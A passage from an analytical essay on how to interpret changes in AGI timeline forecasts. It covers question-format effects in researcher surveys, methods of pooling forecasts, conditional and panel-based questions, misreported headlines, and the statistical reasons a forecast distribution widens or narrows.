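In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers gave later forecasts when asked how likely a milestone was by a fixed year than when asked for the year it would reach a fixed probability. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. They also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they entered it. Extrapolating from those answers gave a median wait of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL when researchers were asked directly.

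The researchers' 2047 for HLMI and LEAP's 2050 for AGI look closer than they would if everyone had answered in the same format. LEAP asked its panelists for a year, and the researchers who gave years had a median of about 2040.

Comparisons between rounds of the same survey are safer, because the same bias affects both and should mostly cancel out. Even the longer of the two 2023 waits, 34 years, was shorter than the 37-year wait from both formats combined in 2022, so the fall in the HLMI median is not an artefact of the format. However, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) mentions changes to the order and flow of the questions between those rounds, and with effects this large it would be rash to assume they made no difference.

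Grace and colleagues treat these effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. If a seemingly unimportant change in the question can double the predicted wait, many respondents probably had no firm date in mind before someone asked. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree.

### How to pool the answers

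Once each respondent has a curve, researchers have to combine hundreds of curves into one. For each year, Grace and colleagues take the mean of everyone's probability that the milestone has arrived, while Adamczewski takes the median.

Suppose three forecasters give these probabilities of arrival.

| | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| Forecaster B | 5% | 50% | 95% |
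| Forecaster C | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Mean | 22% | 48% | 78% |
| Median | 5% | 50% | 95% |

The even-chance date is around 2060 with either method, but between 2040 and 2100 the mean rises by only 56 percentage points, while the median rises by 90. A's high answer raises the mean in 2040, and C's low answer lowers it in 2100. The median doesn't depend on how extreme those answers are, so it starts lower, finishes higher and makes the forecast look more certain.

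Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and the four separate occupations. It was most extreme for FAOL. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, answers clustered near 0% and near 100%. When answers are this polarised, the median can change abruptly if a few people move from one cluster to the other.

The mean suits someone who thinks any of the forecasters could be right but can't tell which. If 40% of a panel were certain that AGI would arrive by 2030 and the rest were certain that it wouldn't, the mean would be 40% and the median 0%. A planner who used the median would ignore a large minority. The median better describes what a typical expert thinks, and a few extreme answers can't distort it.

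Other methods work badly on this survey. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities gives absurd results because a few people wrote down enormous numbers. The mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, against a median of 20, and the mean for FAOL was about 784,000 years. The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to confident answers. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives about 3.2%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean only falls to about 5%, but the geometric result drops to about 1%. The geometric method fails when individual probabilities reach 0% or 100%, as many did here.

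Adamczewski also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he regards them as two ways of asking the same question. His headline result differs from the earlier ones as follows.

| Answers | Pooling method | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

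The combined forecast has a median 26 years later than the HLMI forecast, and its range from 20% to 80% is 55 years wide instead of 79. The range is also proportionally narrower. Counted from 2023, its far end is about 3 times as distant as its near end, compared with almost 11 times for the HLMI range. Someone who found the two curves in different publications could conclude that researchers had become more certain and more sceptical, even though no respondent had changed an answer.

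Merging the questions can't explain why the 80% date moved earlier. In 2110, the HLMI curve is at 80% and the FAOL curve is at 50%, so their mean is only about 65%, and the merged forecast would not reach 80% until after 2110. The earlier date of 2103 must come almost entirely from using the median.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it mainly for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether you take the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. He is much more confident that a published forecast should show the spread of individual opinion, which the smooth pooled curve hides. Half of the respondents' curves gave automation by 2048 a probability between 1% and 60%, and the rest fell outside that range.

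How the curves were fitted mattered less than how they were pooled. Grace and colleagues used gamma curves, which can pass exactly through only two of a respondent's three points. In the worst cases, the fitted curve missed the 10% or 90% point badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the pooled result hardly changed.

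The pooling method may matter for the next comparison in this series. Adamczewski reported in 2024 that AI Impacts planned to use his code for future rounds. The code can pool answers in more than one way, so anyone who compares the 2023 curve with one from the December 2024 round should check that both use the same method. Smaller processing choices can also change results. The 2022 survey's HLMI median changed from 2059 to 2060 after minor changes to the code and data cleaning.

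### Who answered

The 2022 survey covered authors from two machine learning conferences, while the 2023 survey covered authors from six publication venues. The new mix of people could have made the 2023 forecasts earlier, so Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences. Their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

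The respondents' backgrounds can't easily explain the change either. In 2023, people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If their share of the sample had grown by 10 percentage points, the pooled date would have moved by only about a year. Even a rise from 0% to 100% would have moved it by about 11 years, less than the 13-year change.

Low response rates are harder to deal with, because the people who take part might have unusual views. Only 17% of those contacted in 2022 and 15% in 2023 took part. Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so the survey doesn't seem to have attracted mainly enthusiasts.

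The way some panels are chosen favors early dates. Commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the pseudonymous writer titotal pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. A gap between that panel and a general survey of researchers may therefore have existed before either group saw any recent evidence. The best way to avoid this problem is to follow the same people over time, as LEAP did when it compared forecasts from 2025 and 2026.

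### Conditions attached to the forecast

LEAP's median of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which is why the even-chance date without that condition falls in the late 2050s. To work out that date, let $p$ be the probability of such agreement before 2100, 80% for the median expert, and $F_c(t)$ the cumulative curve for the cases where it happens. The overall probability by year $t$, for any year before 2100, is

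$$F(t) = p \times F_c(t).$$

Setting $F(t)$ to 0.5 and $p$ to 0.8 gives $F_c(t) = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, so the date with a 50% chance is the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast. This is halfway between the median, 2050, and the 75th percentile, 2065, so linear interpolation gives about 2057. By the same method, the date with a 25% chance moves from 2039 to about 2042. The date with a 75% chance moves much further, to the 94th percentile of the conditional forecast, which is between 2065 and 2100. Removing the condition makes the forecast later and wider, especially for the later dates.

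The 2057 date is approximate because multiplying two of a panel's medians may not give the median of the panelists' individual results. Suppose three panelists give AGI before 2100 probabilities of 95%, 80% and 50%. If it does arrive before 2100, they give it 80%, 40% and 50% chances of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's two answers gives probabilities for 2050 of 76%, 32% and 25%, with a median of 32%. To get an exact figure, the Forecasting Research Institute would have to multiply each panelist's answers before taking the median.

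Forecasters can also add a condition partway through a series, as the AI Futures Project did in August 2026 when it made its forecasts conditional on no deliberate slowdown. The group's earlier documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for a slowdown, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed there wouldn't be one. So nobody can say exactly how much of the shift between April and August came from the new condition.

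The newer forecasts assume no slowdown, so using them for planning requires adding the chance of one back in. Kokotajlo's August median for AC was November 2027. Someone who accepts that forecast but sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay AC past that date would put the probability of AC by then at roughly $0.8 \times 0.5$, or 40%. A new law that slowed development would make AGI less likely in the near term without changing this conditional forecast.

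### Predicting what a panel will say

For LEAP's AGI question, panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. That could happen later than AGI itself if panelists are slow to recognise it, or earlier if they are too easily impressed. The institute uses wording like this because it needs a way to settle the answer in order to score its forecasters.

A similar question in LEAP's first wave caused a dispute. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. Its report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario, but the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose that scenario in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, argues that the report confused three quantities: the probability of rapid progress,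 the probability that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who would choose it.

These can differ widely. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then $0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2$, or about 36%. titotal calculates that a similar person's best answer for the share of panelists choosing "rapid" would be about 35% under squared-error scoring, which the institute used, and about 20% under absolute-error scoring. Respondents would have had to work this out during a long survey, from a question three and a half pages long that at least one superforecaster admitted misreading.

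The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It also defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct question about progress would be impossible to score. Ezra Karger of the institute argued that predicting the panel's verdict also separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what their peers will think. The mistake affected one of 18 questions, and several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings.

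The answers are still hard to interpret, even though the scoring argument is good. titotal points out that someone who expects a 50% chance of rapid progress and trusts the panel could give the same answer as someone who thinks the panel will choose at random. Asking for both a direct probability and a prediction about the panel would distinguish these two respondents. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one included household robots that could load a dishwasher by the end of 2030, while the Metaculus median for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Such an ambitious slow scenario may have raised respondents' idea of normal progress.

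The later AGI question avoids the worst of this problem because panelists gave a real probability. Their answers still combine a belief about AI with a belief about the panel, but the second belief changes the answer little for anyone who trusts the panel. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100, and thinks the majority has a 5% chance of being wrong whether or not AGI has arrived, should answer 77%. The forecast date could be affected more, since a panelist who expects the panel to take five years to agree that AGI has arrived would give a date five years later with the same view of AI.

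### The number in the headline

The January 2026 newspaper reports that compared AI 2027's mode with a new model output made several of these mistakes at once. The *Washington Post* also compared that mode with Kokotajlo's new median.

Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of between two and three years. Measuring from 2027 makes the delay look about a year longer, between three and four years, because the 2027 figure is a different statistic from the median.

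The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* also credited the forecast to the wrong person. The model's website by default displayed results based on Lifland's inputs, and the newspapers presented them as Kokotajlo's view. Lifland's median for AC was more than two years later than Kokotajlo's at the time, so mixing up the two forecasters could create a "delay" as large as the real one. The AI Futures Project objected to the reports but admitted it hadn't displayed its old medians or new mode very prominently. It has since changed the website to show results from Kokotajlo's inputs first.

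Because the forecasters adjust their model's output, it also matters whether a headline gives the model's date or a person's. In January 2026, Lifland's median was about a year and a half later than the model's for AC, but about a year and a half earlier for TED-AI. He thought the model predicted too slow a pace after AC because it left out automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Comparing the model's date with Lifland's could therefore suggest a shift, in either direction, as large as the one he actually made that April.

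Adamczewski suggests summarising the researcher survey with two points on the curve instead of the median. His shortest summary gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Two points also make some errors easier to catch, because a reader can see whether the whole forecast moved or only one end.

### A short checklist

Before treating a difference between two forecasts as a change of mind:

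- Find the exact definition that the forecasters saw, even if both sources use the same name for the milestone.
- See whether respondents gave years or probabilities, and whether the order or wording of the questions changed.
- Find out how the publisher pooled the answers. If the method changed, ask for both sets of answers pooled the same way.
- Look for results from people who answered both times, or at least from the same kind of people.
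- Write down every "if" attached to either forecast, then remove the conditions or apply the same ones to both.
- If the question is about what a panel will decide, allow for the chance that the panel is late or wrong.
- Compare a median with a median, from the same person or the same model.

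## Why a distribution widens or narrows

When two forecasts pass every check on that list and the newer one is wider, the forecaster often knows more than before, because learning something important can make a forecaster less certain. A group's forecast can also narrow when nobody in the group has learned anything. An outsider can usually tell whether a change in width came from new information.

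### How learning can make a forecaster less certain

A hypothetical forecaster is considering two hypotheses about when AGI will arrive. The "fast" hypothesis has a mean arrival date of 2030 and a standard deviation of 2 years, and the "slow" one has a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 10 years. The standard deviation is a typical distance from the mean, and the variance is its square, so the variances are 4 and 100. The forecaster gives the fast hypothesis a 90% probability.

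The variance within each hypothesis averages $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 100 = 13.6$. Not knowing which hypothesis is right adds $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 20^2 = 36$, because the two means are 20 years apart. The total variance is 49.6, which gives a standard deviation of 7.0 years.

Now suppose researchers are about to run a test that AI has a 92% chance of failing if the slow hypothesis is right and a 10% chance of failing if the fast one is.

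| | Chance of this result | Probability of "fast" | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | 90% | 2032 | 49.6 | 7.0 years | 7 years |
| AI fails | 18.4% | 50% | 2040 | 152 | 12.3 years | 30 years |
| AI passes | 81.6% | 99% | 2030 | 8.9 | 3.0 years | 5 years |

If AI fails the test, the variance triples. The forecaster has still gained information, because a good test has cast serious doubt on the favoured hypothesis.

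A failure is the less likely result, though, and on average the test reduces the variance. Weighted by their chances, the two possible variances average 35.2, compared with 49.6 before. This follows from the law of total variance. If $T$ is the arrival date and $X$ is the result of the test, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid X)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[T \mid X]).$$

The left side is today's variance. The first term on the right is the average variance the forecaster expects to have after seeing the result, and the second term measures how much the result is likely to move the mean. The second term is 14.4 in the example and can never be negative, so a rational forecaster can't expect evidence to increase the variance, though a particular finding may increase it.

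The law doesn't apply to the 80% interval, which most forecasters publish. In this example, the interval is about 7 years wide before the test and will average about 10 years afterwards. Before the test, the slow hypothesis has only a 10% chance, so nearly all of its dates fall beyond the far end of the interval. A failed test makes that hypothesis more likely, which extends the interval to include them. A forecaster who gives a small chance to a very different future should not be surprised if the published interval widens.

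The variance also isn't finite for anyone who gives AGI some chance of never arriving. Forecasters can avoid this problem by asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2035. If the probability of yes is $p$, the variance is $p(1 - p)$, which is largest at 50%. Strong evidence that raises the probability from 10% to 40% therefore makes the forecaster less sure of the answer, and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.24.

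### Disconcerting and negative learning

Climate scientists have the same problem with climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty* (Hannart et al., 2013) uses the term "disconcerting learning" for cases in which better knowledge leads to greater uncertainty.

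*Uncertain future of climate uncertainty* (Curry, 2013) quotes their finding that disconcerting learning usually happens when the evidence is surprising but inconclusive and the current distribution is lopsided or heavy-tailed. Timeline distributions are usually both lopsided and heavy-tailed. The failed test above was also surprising but inconclusive, since the forecaster had given failure less than a one-in-five chance and it left the two hypotheses equally likely.

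Hannart and colleagues expect the uncertainty to fall again once further evidence confirms the surprise. In the example, more failed tests might reduce the probability of the fast hypothesis to 10%, which would lower the standard deviation from 12.3 years to 11.2. Ruling out the fast hypothesis altogether would lower it to 10. That is still more than the original 7.0, because the slow hypothesis covers a wider range of dates. Even conclusive evidence for later arrival can therefore leave a forecast with a wider spread in years than it had before.

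"Negative learning" is an older term in climate research for new information that moves beliefs away from the truth. Hannart and colleagues distinguish this increase in bias from "disconcerting learning," which is an increase in spread. Either can happen without the other.

| Hypothesis that is actually right | Result | Chance, if that hypothesis is right | Spread | Mean | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
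| Slow | AI fails | 92% | Wider | Closer to the truth | Disconcerting only |
| Slow | AI passes | 8% | Narrower | Further from the truth | Negative only |
| Fast | AI fails | 10% | Wider | Further from the truth | Both |
| Fast | AI passes | 90% | Narrower | Closer to the truth | Neither |

Readers can see whether the new forecast is wider, but they can't know whether it is closer to the truth until AGI arrives. The second row is probably the worst case for a planner, because a misleading result has made the forecaster more confident and nothing in the forecast looks wrong.

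Hannart and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about climate sensitivity is a poor measure of progress in climate science. The same is true of AGI, where a forecast can narrow without anyone understanding the subject better, or widen without the earlier work having been wasted.

### What waiting does

A forecast changes as time passes, even without other news. Pruss (2023), in *Predictability of future credence changes*, explains this with a story by the philosopher Alan Hájek. A cable installer will come tomorrow between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and you think morning and afternoon are equally likely. Shortly after 8, if the installer hasn't come, you have ruled out some of the morning but none of the afternoon, so the afternoon has become more likely, as you could have predicted the night before.

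A forecaster can rationally think a probability is likely to rise, as long as a less likely but larger fall balances the rise. Suppose an installer is equally likely to arrive at any minute between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., so the probability of an afternoon visit starts at 50%. By 10 a.m., there is a 25% chance that the installer has already come, which reduces that probability to zero, and a 75% chance that you are still waiting, which raises it to two thirds. The average is $0.25 \times 0 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 50\%$, the same as at the start. A rational forecaster's expected future probability always equals the present one, which is called the martingale property.

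Each year that passes without AGI rules out the earliest dates in a forecast, so readers should expect the forecast to move a little later unless other news moves it earlier. In the Forethought essay, Ord gives Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast split by US presidential term, which shows how large the shift can be.

| Presidential term | Kokotajlo's probability for TED-AI | If it hasn't arrived by January 2029 |
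|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | |
| 2029 to 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| 2033 to 2037 | 13% | 18% |
| Later, or never | 24% | 33% |

The right-hand column shows each remaining probability divided by 72%, the total left after the first term. The chance for 2029 to 2033 rises from 35% to 49%, so someone planning for that term has more reason for urgency. But 49% is just short of half, so the median moves from December 2030 to about spring 2033, in the next term. A newspaper could truthfully report that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast by more than two years, although he would have learned only that TED-AI hadn't arrived yet.

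The median wait would have shortened only slightly, from nearly five years in January 2026 to a little over four in January 2029.

Whether waiting also widens a forecast depends on how the hazard rate changes over time. The installer has a deadline, so the hazard rises through the day and the forecast narrows, from an eight-hour window to a four-hour one by noon. AGI has no deadline that would force its hazard to rise. The next table compares two invented forecasters. One thinks the hazard is always 10% a year. The other thinks it is either 20% or 2% a year, and initially considers these equally likely. All waits are measured from the date of the forecast.

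| Forecaster | Median wait | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year, today | 6.6 years | 1 to 22 years |
| 10% a year, after five years without AGI | 6.6 years | 1 to 22 years |
| 20% or 2% a year, today | 8.4 years | 0.9 to 80 years |
| 20% or 2% a year, after five years without AGI | 19 years | 1.5 to 99 years |

A forecaster who assumes a single constant hazard learns nothing from waiting about how much longer AGI will take, so the distribution moves one year later every year and keeps its shape. The other forecaster, who began evenly split between hazards of 2% and 20% a year, does learn from waiting, because five years without AGI are much more likely at 2% than at 20%. After those five years, the probability of the slower rate has risen from 50% to 73%, the average hazard has fallen from 11% to about 7%, and the forecast is later and wider.

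Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts eventually behave like this second case, because in both of them the hazard peaks and then falls.

Readers can separate the effect of waiting from other causes of change by deleting the past years from the old distribution and rescaling the remaining probabilities to total 100%, as in the earlier comparison of Metaculus forecasts for general AI. If the new forecast matches the result, the forecaster has learned only that AGI hasn't arrived. Any difference must come from other evidence or from a change of judgement.

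Around New Year 2026, a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether it should expect to be less uncertain about the arrival of AC after another year of data. Lifland answered that the uncertainty should go down in expectation "or else we're messing something up", but that it could easily go up. If the year's evidence pointed to the same dates or earlier ones, the forecasters would probably become at least slightly more confident. If it pointed to later dates, he said, they might become less confident for two reasons. The distribution has a long right tail, so a later forecast spreads the uncertainty over more years. The model also assumes that computing power and the number of human researchers will grow more slowly later on, so the same remaining progress would take longer.

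Lifland's answer is right about variance, but his group publishes 80% intervals, which aren't guaranteed to narrow even on average. His answer also implies that the direction of a shift partly predicts the change in width. When a forecast moves earlier and narrows, some of the narrowing comes from the shape of the distribution and isn't a separate finding.

### Trusting the model more, or less

In August 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project adjusted the same model's output in opposite directions. Kokotajlo's forecast was slightly more confident than the model's, while Halstead's was less confident.

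Kokotajlo's reason was that three methods of estimating when AC will arrive gave similar dates. As the AI Futures Project explains, the original method extrapolates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. A newer one extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The third extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a guess at what that company would be earning when AC arrives. Kokotajlo guessed the inputs to each method without working out the answers in advance, and was struck by how similar the dates were.

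How much confidence this adds depends on how independent the methods are. Suppose each method has a typical error of 12 months. If the errors are unrelated, the average of the three dates has a typical error of about 7 months. More generally, if the errors have correlation $\rho$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 (1 + 2\rho)}{3}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is about 10 months, and with a correlation of 0.8 it is about 11, so the two extra methods add very little. Methods with highly correlated errors also tend to agree whether or not they are right.

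Each of the three methods helps to set how advanced AI must be to count as AC, and the same model then calculates when AI will reach that level. If the model is wrong about how fast computing power or algorithms will improve, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. The same person also chose the inputs to all three methods. The group admits that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the results of a simplified uplift model before setting his own uplift inputs.

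The forecasters aren't independent either. In the simplified uplift model, Kokotajlo assumed that AI currently makes coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every 5 months, and that AC corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Kokotajlo thought surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of only 3.6 months, which would shorten the wait to 15 months. He chose 5 partly out of deference to Lifland and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought progress was slower. Deferring to them may well have been wise, but it makes Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts support each other less than two separate estimates would.

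For Kokotajlo's fourth method, the group compared real events with its AI 2027 scenario and estimated that progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which would bring AC in mid-2027. This check is somewhat more independent because the group wrote the scenario in 2025, but the comparison includes uplift, so it has some overlap with the other methods. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier because of it. Since the methods have so much in common, small adjustments like these seem about right, and a large gain in confidence would have been hard to defend.

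Halstead started from a model output of 70% for AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. One worry was that AI might become good at narrow technical work while its judgement and reliability lagged behind, which would slow the uplift trend. Another was that some of the model's input data were rough and hadn't been updated since December. Halstead also allowed for unknown problems, which seemed more likely to delay AC than to speed it up.

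A cut of 10 percentage points nearly doubles the chance that AC arrives after January 2035, from a little over 10% to 20%. You can get the adjusted figures by giving the model a 75% chance of being roughly right, and assuming that otherwise AC has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2035. The combined chance is then $0.75 \times 70\% + 0.25 \times 30\% = 60\%$ by 2030 and $0.75 \times 90\% + 0.25 \times 50\% = 80\%$ by 2035. Halstead didn't describe the adjustment this way, but the example shows how moderate doubt about a model can produce a long tail.

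Lifland has some evidence that this kind of doubt improves forecasts. The group's older model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly more advanced milestone than AC, in December 2028. Lifland didn't fully trust the model and gave a median of 2030, which he now considers the better forecast. In August he again set his forecast later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes, but by less than before, because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

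Neither Kokotajlo's extra confidence nor Halstead's extra doubt was a direct response to something AI had done. When forecasters adjust a model's output, readers can ask for the unadjusted figures too, to see how much of a change in width came from the model and how much from the forecaster's trust in it.

### Why a group's forecast can narrow when nobody has learned anything

The law of total variance also applies to a pooled distribution that averages the forecasters' probabilities. Imagine drawing one forecaster at random and then drawing a date from that person's distribution. If $I$ is the forecaster, the variance of the date is

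$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[T \mid I]).$$

The first term on the right is the average individual uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement between forecasters' means. The pooled distribution can narrow because either term falls.

Suppose four forecasters expect AGI in 2030, 2035, 2040 and 2075, and each has a standard deviation of 5 years.

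| What happens | Average individual variance | Variance from disagreement | Standard deviation of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 | 312.5 | 18.4 years |
| Everyone moves halfway to the group's average | 25 | 78.1 | 10.2 years |
| The forecaster who said 2075 leaves | 25 | 16.7 | 6.5 years |
| Everyone halves their own standard deviation | 6.25 | 312.5 | 17.9 years |

The pooled forecast narrows most when someone leaves, even though the remaining forecasters haven't changed their forecasts. The departure also moves the mean from 2045 to 2035. Individual forecasters become more certain only in the bottom row, and the pooled forecast hardly changes there.

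The disagreement in this example is extreme. In LEAP's first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance in the experts' pooled forecasts and disagreement for 51%. The pool's standard deviation would therefore fall by about 30% if all the experts adopted the same mean but kept their own uncertainty. Members of the public disagree more, and their individual uncertainty accounted for only 37% of the variance.

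These percentages are averages over many questions about AI, none of them about when AGI will arrive. The split varies by question. For the share of American work hours that people will do with help from generative AI, individual uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance for 2025 but only 53% for 2030, so disagreement made up a larger share for the later year. The reverse was true for the share of drug sales from drugs that AI helped to discover. The figures also depend on assumptions about the tails, because panelists gave only their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and the researchers had to fit a curve to them.

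Disagreement can fall because forecasters share evidence and find the same argument convincing, in which case the agreement reflects something they have learned. But people may also move towards the average because they don't want to look foolish, or because they assume that the others know better. This herding can make a pool look well informed when most of its members are copying a few.

A change in membership is easier to detect. The number of experts who completed LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by 4% between the second and third. Nothing suggests that the people who left had unusual views, but if they did, a 23% loss could change the spread of the pool's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by following the same people from 2025 to 2026. Herding is still possible, since the institute had published the first set of forecasts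 and panelists could have read them.

The best protection is to publish the two kinds of spread separately, as Adamczewski does for the 2023 researcher survey. He gives the typical expert's 20% and 80% dates for full automation, as well as the range of the middle half of the experts' answers, which for 2103 runs from 25% to 100%. If a later survey reported the same 20% and 80% dates but a smaller range of answers, readers would know that the experts agreed more but the typical expert was no more certain.

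### Does lasting disagreement require a broad forecast?

In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that individuals should make their own forecasts broad because experts still disagree after years of debate. Someone with a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that equally smart and informed people see things more clearly, even though that happens half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all of their evidence. His other argument is that many of the experts have broad distributions themselves.

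The two-hypothesis example supports Ord more strongly than one might expect. If "fast" and "slow" are the views of two experts instead of two hypotheses, someone who completely trusts the fast expert has a standard deviation of 2 years. Giving the slow expert a 10% chance of being right raises it to 7 years, and giving both an equal chance raises it to more than 12. To keep it down to 3 years, you would have to be 99% sure that the fast expert is right. If you began by trusting the two equally, you would need evidence that was 99 times as likely if the fast expert is right as if the slow one is.

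The best reply to Ord's argument is that it applies only to people who are equally well placed to judge, and many forecasters aren't. Few of the researchers in the 2023 survey had thought much about the subject, and their answers depended heavily on the format of the question. Some of the spread in their answers is noise, which is no reason to doubt your own forecast. Forecasters also disagree because they are predicting different milestones or have seen different evidence. LEAP's experts, for example, gave their AGI dates before METR published its estimate for Anthropic.

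Another objection to copying the spread of a pool is mathematical. Murphy and colleagues warn that a pool may not be the most accurate way to combine forecasts, and cite research showing that a pool of well-calibrated forecasts is itself miscalibrated. Suppose AGI by 2035 starts out at 50%, and two forecasters each find a separate clue that raises their probability to 80%. Averaging their forecasts gives 80%. But each clue multiplied the odds by 4, so someone with both clues would have odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. The average is too cautious because it does not account for the forecasters knowing different things. Ord suggests that one "could do a lot worse" than mixing the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. That is probably true, but the mixture may be broader than the combined evidence justifies.

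Ord anticipates part of the reply, noting that experts on both sides have responded to evidence. He cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that "long timelines" used to mean no sign of AGI within 30 years, while many people with that label now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. Ord also reports that between 2023 and early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later while Erdil's moved earlier. The errors therefore weren't all on one side, even if Toner's observation suggests that the long-timelines side has been too slow to update.

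Ord's other argument has weakened since he wrote the essay. By August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AC was only a little over three years wide. AC is an easier milestone than the one Ord used, but that interval still shows that an informed forecaster can hold a fairly narrow view. Halstead's and Lifland's intervals were far wider.

The reply gives good reasons to trust some forecasters more than others, and to hold a somewhat narrower distribution than simple pooling would produce. But it doesn't justify a standard deviation of two or three years, because that would require near-certainty that everyone who expects a much later date is wrong. A reader with no special evidence should therefore accept Ord's conclusion and keep a broad distribution. A critic who commented on the Forethought essay on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts the broad distribution but thinks most people should still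 focus on short timelines.

### Diagnosing a change in width

More than one of these causes can operate at once, so it helps to check all of them before settling on an explanation.

| Cause | Signs | What you can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports the hypothesis that the forecaster already favoured | The interval narrows, the median moves little, and the forecaster can name the evidence | The forecaster has reason to be more certain, but could still have been misled |
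| Surprising but inconclusive evidence | The median moves and the interval widens, especially at the far end | The forecaster has learned something, and more evidence of the same kind may narrow the forecast again |
| AGI hasn't arrived yet | The new forecast matches the old one after you delete the past years and rescale | Only that AGI hasn't arrived; a later median isn't a separate discovery |
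| The whole forecast has moved closer | The waits to the near end, median and far end shrink by about the same factor | The forecaster expects AGI sooner, but is no more precise in proportion to the wait |
| Several methods agree | The interval narrows without new data about AI | A little more confidence if the methods share inputs, and more if they don't |
| Doubt about a model | The forecaster's tails are fatter than the model's | The forecaster trusts the model less; AI progress may not have changed |
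| Forecasters move closer together | The pool narrows, but individual intervals don't | They disagree less; find out whether they shared evidence or copied one another |
| The panel has changed | The pool changes, but people who answered both times don't | Nothing about when AGI will arrive |

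## Whether recent AI progress justifies earlier dates

A forecaster who moves their AGI date earlier because of a new test result has to turn that result into a date. Forecasters usually choose an indicator that rises as AI improves, fit a trend to it, decide what level would count as AGI, and adjust for feedback and bottlenecks. Feedback occurs when AI speeds up the research that improves AI. A bottleneck is something that research needs but AI can't make available faster, such as computing power for experiments.

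If the indicator doubles at a steady rate, the calculation before any adjustment is short. With a doubling time $d$, a current value $x$ and a target level $L$, the wait is

$$d \times \log_2(L/x).$$

An error in the doubling time changes the forecast wait by the same proportion. Errors in the other two inputs matter less, because the formula takes their logarithm. With a doubling time of 4 months, setting the target ten times too low makes the forecast about 13 months too early. Forecasters mostly have to guess how much feedback will shorten the wait and how much bottlenecks will lengthen it.

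### Time horizons

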